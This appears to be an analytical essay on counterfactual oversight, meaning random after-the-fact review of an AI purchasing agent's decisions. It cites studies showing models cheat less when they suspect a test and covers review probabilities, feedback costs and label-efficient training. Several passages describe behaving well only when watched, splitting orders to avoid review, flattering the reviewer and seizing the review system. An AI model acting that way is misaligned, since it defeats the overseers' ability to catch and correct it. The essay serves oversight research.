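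Suspecting a test doesn't always change an agent's behavior. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misjudged what a test was for. Just telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, upward if the description was correct and downward if it was wrong.

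An experiment on a newer model found a larger effect from a single sentence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The line also hints at what the test is about, so this is compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

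These results are a serious problem for a company that stages its reviews. If the manager invents an order as a test, the agent may notice that the supplier doesn't exist and write an unusually honest memo. Under counterfactual oversight, the order is real and the company selects it for review only after the agent has acted, so the agent has no sign of a review to detect. A model might suspect a test in 96 percent of the reviewed cases, but if it is equally suspicious in the unreviewed cases, it can't use that suspicion to behave well only in the reviewed ones.

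Realistic copies of real cases come close to this, but a model may behave differently in a copy even if it doesn't recognize it as one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used replayed conversations to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. For one habit, "calculator hacking", they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the replay and the real environment. Selecting real cases afterwards avoids such differences because it needs no copies.

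The advantage depends on how the company selects and handles orders for review. If it collects extra documents for the selected orders before the agent decides, or never reviews orders above $10,000, the agent can learn to predict whether an order will be reviewed. None of these experiments trained a model on real cases chosen at random after it had acted, so the claim that this method keeps a model from recognizing tests is supported by reasoning about random selection, not by experimental results.

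That logic also assumes that a review can still matter when it happens. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model which behaves well only to satisfy its grader may stop doing so when it realizes that nobody is actively monitoring it any more. Such a purchasing agent could place honest orders for years, because any of them might be reviewed, and then have the chance to place one that would give it control of the review system. The company is as likely to select that order for review as any other, but the agent would control the system before the manager could rate the order.

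## What rare and late reviews cost in feedback

An agent with exactly the intended motive will still place bad orders if it predicts the manager's ratings badly. When reviews are rare and late, the agent has few ratings to learn from, corrections arrive late, and uncommon faults may escape review for years. Choosing actions with a less accurate predictor can also bring back undeserved approval, even if the agent never influences anyone.

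### Faults that reviews miss or catch too late

Suppose a fleet of purchasing agents, all copies of one model, makes 1,000 decisions a minute. It makes ten million decisions in about a week, and at Christiano's review probability of 0.001 percent the manager reviews about 100 of them. If the agents make a particular mistake in one decision in 10,000, they make it about 1,000 times that week. The chance that the 100 reviews include at least one of these decisions is

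1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 1 percent

A 95 percent chance requires about 30,000 reviews, which would take this fleet nearly six years.

Each faulty decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of review, so the agents make an average of 100,000 faulty decisions before the manager sees one. That average is the same for common and rare faults, but the agents take longer to reach it when the fault is rare. Late review adds the faulty decisions that the agents make while the manager is still working or waiting. If a review takes three hours, for example, the agents make 180,000 more decisions before it ends.

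| How often the fault occurs | Average time until a faulty decision comes up for review | Faulty decisions by then | More during a three-hour review | More during a one-year wait |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Every decision | 100 minutes | 100,000 | 180,000 | 526 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 week | 100,000 | 1,800 | 5.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 years | 100,000 | 18 | 53,000 |

With three-hour reviews, the delay matters mainly for common faults, and for rare ones nearly all the damage comes from the low review probability. The table's figures are optimistic because the manager may not recognize the fault at first sight or be able to correct the whole fleet at once. Raising the review probability to 1 in 100 would cut the 100,000 faulty decisions to 100, but ten reviews would then start every minute. At six minutes each, they would keep 60 reviewers busy around the clock.

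The manager can give part of the verdict early. In *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, Christiano suggests judging early whether a plan is safe, with another AI system checking that the plan won't compromise the overseer's ability to evaluate it, and judging later whether it worked. The manager could spend a few minutes checking the purchasing agent's order for fraud and judge the chairs' durability next year. This shortens the delay in feedback on faults that are visible in the order itself. If the simulator is accurate, simulated outcomes can also shorten the delay for some other faults.

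As a precaution for the long wait, Christiano also suggests giving honest plans nearly the highest possible score and detected manipulation a very low one. Suppose that, on his scale from −1 to 1, an honest plan gets 0.9, a successful manipulation 1 and a detected one −1. Manipulation then has the higher expected score only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. But the overseer must be willing to give 0.9 to a plan that may prove mediocre, which leaves little room to score better plans higher.

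A good predictor can also correct some errors before any review. *Human in counterfactual loop* points out that predicted approval can change with the circumstances if the agent notices the change and can work out how the overseer would respond. If the company cuts its furniture budget, a capable agent can infer that the manager will now object to expensive chairs. It's less likely to notice that the manager has changed their mind about warranties.

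### How many ratings a budget buys

Even a simple preference takes many ratings to establish. Suppose the manager's ratings of short and long memos differ by one point on average, and the ratings of each kind have a standard deviation of two points. With 32 ratings of each kind, the observed difference would typically be about twice its standard error. An agent that gets five of its 500 orders reviewed each year would need about 13 years to collect those 64 ratings.

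Learning a task from scratch takes far more feedback. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured their Oracle's progress in erased rounds. At a review probability of 0.001 percent, 500 erasures would take 50 million questions, and their Oracle only had to learn the profits of 26 companies. The REALab test ran for roughly 100 million training steps.

Ratings also go out of date when the agent changes. A company can train any number of systems on the same database of example answers, but a rating describes what one system did. Christiano noted that a system's answers change as it learns, so its developers need fresh feedback. Ratings of the old agent's orders may not reveal much about a new agent that has found other suppliers and writes different memos.

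In 100 hours of reviewing, the company can get 1,000 six-minute reviews or 20 five-hour ones. Suppose it wants to know how the manager would rate a certain kind of order after careful study, and single ratings again scatter by two points. Averaging leaves a random error of 2/√1,000 = 0.06 points with the short reviews and 2/√20 = 0.45 with the long ones. But averaging doesn't remove bias. If a slanted memo adds one point to every six-minute rating, the short reviews are off by a full point however many the company collects. The long reviews are more accurate whenever the memo's bias exceeds about 0.44 points, assuming that five hours are enough to see through the memo.

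Long reviews are much less likely to include a rare fault, because the company can do fewer of them in 100 hours. If a fault affects one order in 100, 20 long reviews have only an 18 percent chance of including an affected order. A thousand six-minute reviews would almost certainly include one, though the reviewer may not recognize the fault in that time. The company could split the 100 hours by giving most orders a short review and a random few of those orders a long one as well. The long reviews would then show how far off the short ones are.

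AI assistance also uses some of the budget. In the procedure in *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, the overseer evaluates an answer by asking the same system smaller questions. The overseer then evaluates one of the smaller answers, picked at random, in the same way, and so on down to a fixed depth. The assistants also need ratings to learn from, so one case drawn for review requires a chain of evaluations.

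### How a weak predictor brings back undeserved approval

Suppose the agent compares 100 orders that the manager would rate equally, and its estimates contain independent errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation *e*. It picks the order with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest upward error, on average about 2.5*e*. If *e* is one point and the manager would rate every order 7, the agent expects a rating of about 9.5 for its choice.

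The excess grows slowly with the number of options, from about 1.5*e* for the best-looking of 10 orders to 3.2*e* for the best of 1,000 and 4.9*e* for the best of a million. It also falls slowly with more ratings. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) notes that in a standard model of prediction with few labels, the total excess error over *T* decisions with *k* labels is of the order of *T*/√*k*, so the excess error per decision is proportional to 1/√*k*. If the errors in predicted approval follow the same rule, halving them takes four times as many ratings. The company would need 400 ratings instead of 100 to reduce the excess from 2.5 points to 1.25. An agent that searches a million options instead of 100 would need nearly four times as many ratings to keep the excess the same.

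When all the orders are equally good, the excess does no harm, and the chosen order is simply rated lower than predicted. It matters when the predictor is more accurate for some kinds of orders than for others. Suppose there are 100 ordinary orders that the manager would rate 7, which the agent can predict to within 0.1 points, and 100 unusual ones that the manager would rate 5, which it can only predict to within one point. On average, the highest predicted approval is 7.25 among the ordinary orders and 7.5 among the unusual ones. The agent will therefore often choose an order that deserves a 5, even though it has not misled the manager or tampered with the ratings. With four times as many ratings of unusual orders, their highest predicted approval would fall to 6.25 on average, and the agent would usually choose an ordinary order.

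The agent can end up choosing flattery in the same way. If few of the rated memos praised the manager's judgment, the agent has little data on how such praise affects ratings and may badly overestimate its effect. Reviewing one of these memos would reveal the mistake, but at a review rate of 0.001 percent, the agent will send 100,000 of them, on average, before one is reviewed.

The obvious precaution is to let the agent search less when it has few ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given number of labels can support. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the labels are comparisons between two answers. With *M* comparisons, an agent can know something about at most 2*M* answers. If all of these are relevant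 to the task at hand, the average gain over an uninformed choice can't exceed

σ × √(2 × ln(1 + 2*M*))

This ceiling is 3.3σ for 100 comparisons and only 4.5σ for 10,000. A second ceiling is σ√(2*K*), where *K* measures how far the optimized agent has moved from its starting behavior. The best *K* grows with the logarithm of *M*. A lower *K* wastes information, and a higher one risks letting the agent exploit errors in the predictor.

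They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. Smaller models learned to predict its preferences from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then picked the answer they scored highest from up to 8,192 for each question. The highest true reward this achieved grew almost exactly in line with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest predictor, that formula explained 99 percent of the variation, compared with 80 percent for √*M*. The trend held when random noise changed a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse.

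The result is partly encouraging for a company with few reviews, because the first ratings produce most of the improvement. But it also means a moderate increase in the review probability won't make heavy optimization safe. The theoretical ceiling is probably too pessimistic for capable agents, because it assumes that a label for one answer gives no information about the others.

### The case that few ratings are enough

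Optimists expect the agent to need ratings only for what it can't learn from other sources, such as the manager's emails or the company's purchasing rules. Christiano made a strong version of this claim in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He expected a sophisticated learner under counterfactual oversight to need about as much data as one that learns without labels. If so, the shortage of ratings would not be a fundamental obstacle.

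Some early evidence suggests that sparse feedback can work. In the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions. That could still be hundreds of times the share in the coin example.

Some theory supports much smaller shares. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) studied a forecaster who learns the true outcome only by asking for it. They proved that the forecaster's average error can eventually match that of the best constant prediction, even if the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of predictions. The natural logarithm rises only from 16 to 23 as the number of decisions grows from ten million to ten billion, so the share of cases that need a label can shrink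 toward zero. But this result is about the long run, and matching the best constant prediction is a low standard for an agent that has to tell good orders from bad ones.

Christiano's practical proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent acts in every case but learns its reward in only a few, and uses the others to understand how its environment works. The purchasing agent would see the price, delivery date and number of returns for every order, and could learn from the rare ratings how much each matters to the manager. Christiano wanted developers to give the agent simple measures like these as hints, while keeping the overseer's rating as the objective. An agent that treated a low return rate as the goal might make returns difficult.

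He also gave a rule for what this should cost. If the overseer is ten times as expensive to run as the agent, the agent has to consult the overseer in fewer than a tenth of its decisions. At a tenth, the reviews cost as much as the agent and double the total bill. Suppose a purchasing decision takes one cent of computing and a six-minute review costs $5, which is 500 times as much. The manager then has to review fewer than 1 order in 500. If the manager reviews 0.001 percent of orders, six-minute reviews add only half a percent to the cost of computing. Five-hour reviews at $250 each add 25 percent, so even they are affordable. Christiano thought that a tenfold slowdown could still be a minor drawback compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether. Wei Dai asked whether semi-supervised reinforcement learning would compete with the ordinary kind, which depends on how much the agent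 can learn from unrated cases.

The fleet calculations already include the saving from sharing ratings across machines. Sharing doesn't reduce the 30,000 reviews needed to find a fault that affects one decision in 10,000. Copies of one model also have the same faults, so any fault the reviews miss is in every copy.

Recent experiments support the idea that more capable models need fewer labels. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, on tasks such as telling true statements from false ones. They measured how often a probe ranks a random pair of examples in the wrong order, which happens half the time with guessing. For each model, this error rate falls toward a floor as the number of labels grows. Getting halfway from chance to the floor took 8,200 labels with a model of half a billion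 parameters and 240 with a model of 72 billion.

According to the fitted curves, a probe on the larger model gets 37 percent of pairs wrong with 100 labels, 14 percent with 1,000 and 7 percent with 10,000. So a week of reviews from the fleet would not be enough even for this model. More labels can't bring the error rate below about 6 percent. If predicted approval has a similar floor, more reviews will eventually stop reducing the errors that the agent can exploit, and only a better model will help. The labels in the experiment were facts or fixed categories, which are easier to learn than the ratings of a manager whose standards vary.

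### What recent methods save

Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 get similar results from far fewer labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the largest measured saving, matching the performance of ordinary RLHF on 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000. Its system updates the language model and reward model continually as choices arrive. For each prompt, it writes sixteen answers and has 100 slightly different versions of the reward model predict which answer in each pair a rater would choose. It then shows a rater the pair on which the predictions vary most. For a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a remark, the system selected "positive" and "Neutral" rather than "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", a pair that would have provided almost no information.

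Asghari and colleagues extrapolate a thousandfold saving in feedback at a million choices, but they have not measured it. A larger reward model, itself trained on human feedback, simulated all the choices. This allowed a fair comparison of the methods, but it didn't test how the methods perform when people get tired or change their minds.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach and reduced labelling by a similar amount, matching or beating standard datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. The closest test of semi-supervised learning is *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025). Its method uses a small number of human preferences to estimate a threshold between good and bad answers, then labels a large pool of unrated answers accordingly. With 1 percent of the preferences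 in a public dataset, it consistently beat strong alternatives that used 10 percent. With this method, if the few real ratings favor slanted memos, the purchasing agent could label thousands of other slanted memos as good.

Written criteria can also replace some ratings. *CDRRM* (2026) uses one model to write a rubric for comparing two answers and a second model to apply it. The rubric writer reached an average score of 85.6 with 1,000 training examples and only 86.0 with 12,000. The model that applies the rubrics stopped improving noticeably after about 3,000. A manager who explains why an order deserves a 3 may teach the agent much more than one who only enters the number.

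These savings make counterfactual oversight more practical, but a review probability of 0.001 percent is still too low for training. At that rate, the fleet would need about 38 years to collect 200,000 ratings and nearly four years to collect 20,000. It seems more realistic to train the agent on many ratings first, then use the rare random reviews to check and adjust it. These methods also don't make a rare fault more likely to come up in a random review.

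### Reviewing high-stakes orders more often

The company could direct more of its reviews to the orders that matter most. Christiano recommended a version of this for training, in which developers oversample important decisions and scale down the rewards for those decisions by the same factor, so that each kind of decision has the right influence overall.

Suppose 1,000 of the ten million orders are high-stakes. With uniform selection, the manager has a 1 percent chance of reviewing at least one of them. The company could instead review 5 percent of the high-stakes orders and 0.0005 percent of the rest, which gives about 50 reviews of each kind.

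| | Uniform selection | Half the reviews on high-stakes orders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected reviews of high-stakes orders | 0.01 | 50 |
| Chance of reviewing a fault in 1 in 10 high-stakes orders | 0.1% | 99% |
| Expected reviews of ordinary orders | 100 | 50 |
| Chance of reviewing a fault in 1 in 100 ordinary orders | 63% | 39% |

The company can correct for the unequal selection by again dividing each rating by the order's review probability. A high-stakes rating then counts 20 times and an ordinary one about 200,000 times, so a few heavily weighted ratings dominate the result. These 100 reviews estimate the average rating of all orders only about as precisely as 50 random reviews would.

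The random-selection guarantee was that reviewed and unreviewed cases contain the same mix of situations and actions. With oversampling they don't, since high-stakes orders are half of the reviewed cases but only a ten-thousandth of all orders. A narrower guarantee remains. If the review probability depends only on the situation *x*, and the draw is otherwise unpredictable, then

P(*a* | *x*, reviewed) = P(*a* | *x*, not reviewed)

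The agent knows that high-stakes orders are more likely to be reviewed, but it can't tell which ones the manager will review, so it can't behave well only on those.

This fails if the agent can choose the category. If orders above $10,000 count as high-stakes, the agent can split a $15,000 order in two and reduce the chance of review by a factor of 10,000. With the correct weights, the agent gains nothing on average from this, because the rare ratings of small orders count for correspondingly more. But the manager will hardly ever see the split orders, so the company should set the category from the original request, before the agent acts.

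The weights are also easy to get wrong. Without a similar correction, the Q-learning agents that Uesato and colleagues analyzed could learn to tamper. If the company skips the weighting, an agent rewarded only when reviewed has a reason to work carefully on large orders and take the speed bonus on small ones.

Oversampling can't do much about decisions that are both extremely rare and extremely important. Christiano thought applying what the agent learns from smaller decisions to larger ones might help, but that otherwise the agent has too few cases to learn from. He suggested using simulations to avoid obvious mistakes. If a single order could bankrupt the company, reviewing it afterward is too late, so the manager has to approve it before the agent places it.

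### Asking about uncertain cases

The company could also review the orders whose ratings the agent finds hardest to predict. This usually teaches the agent more per review, but reviewing only these orders gives up the random-selection guarantee completely. Orders whose ratings the agent can predict confidently then have no chance of review, and no weighting can correct for that.

The agent's confident mistakes are the dangerous ones. Suppose it learned from early ratings that the manager likes long warranties, and it now confidently predicts an 8 for any memo that mentions one. The manager has since had trouble claiming on a warranty and would give these memos a 3. Reviewing only the cases the agent is uncertain about will never reveal this mistake, but random reviews eventually will.

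The company can keep part of the guarantee by drawing 50 of its 100 reviews uniformly and using the other 50 for uncertain cases. Every order then still has at least a 0.0005 percent chance of being reviewed. The company can weight the ratings as before, or use only the uniform half to check how the agent is doing. Confident mistakes take twice as long to find as with 100 random reviews, but learning about everything else is faster.

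Asghari and colleagues' system goes through prompts in random order and chooses only which two answers to show the rater. A company could likewise draw orders at random, have the agent write several alternatives for each, and ask the manager about the two most informative ones. The orders would remain a fair sample of real use. The manager would also sometimes judge options that the agent would never have picked, such as the refurbished chairs it wrongly expects the manager to dislike. But the two options might not include the order the agent actually placed, so the manager would have to rate that one as well to keep checking the agent's real behavior. Asghari and colleagues suggest extending their method to choose the prompts too, which would remove the random sample.

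Asking about uncertain cases doesn't always save labels either. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested the approach on simulated control tasks, mostly with artificial labels that contained no disagreement. With labels from a crowd of real people, choosing questions by uncertainty did much worse than choosing them at random on two of the tasks, probably because the people had different preferences, which the method could not represent. A purchasing agent might similarly be most uncertain about orders on which two managers disagree, and it could use all its reviews on them without learning anything useful.

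Better theory may make selective review more dependable. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of labels according to how hard the particular problem is. Work by van Erven and co-authors on yes-or-no forecasts comes closer to what the manager needs, because their forecaster uses few labels when the problem is easy but always uses enough to keep the best possible worst-case guarantee. When one source of advice is clearly better than the others, the number of labels is roughly the square root of the number of forecasts, so ten million decisions would require about 3,200 labels, 32 times the manager's 100 reviews.
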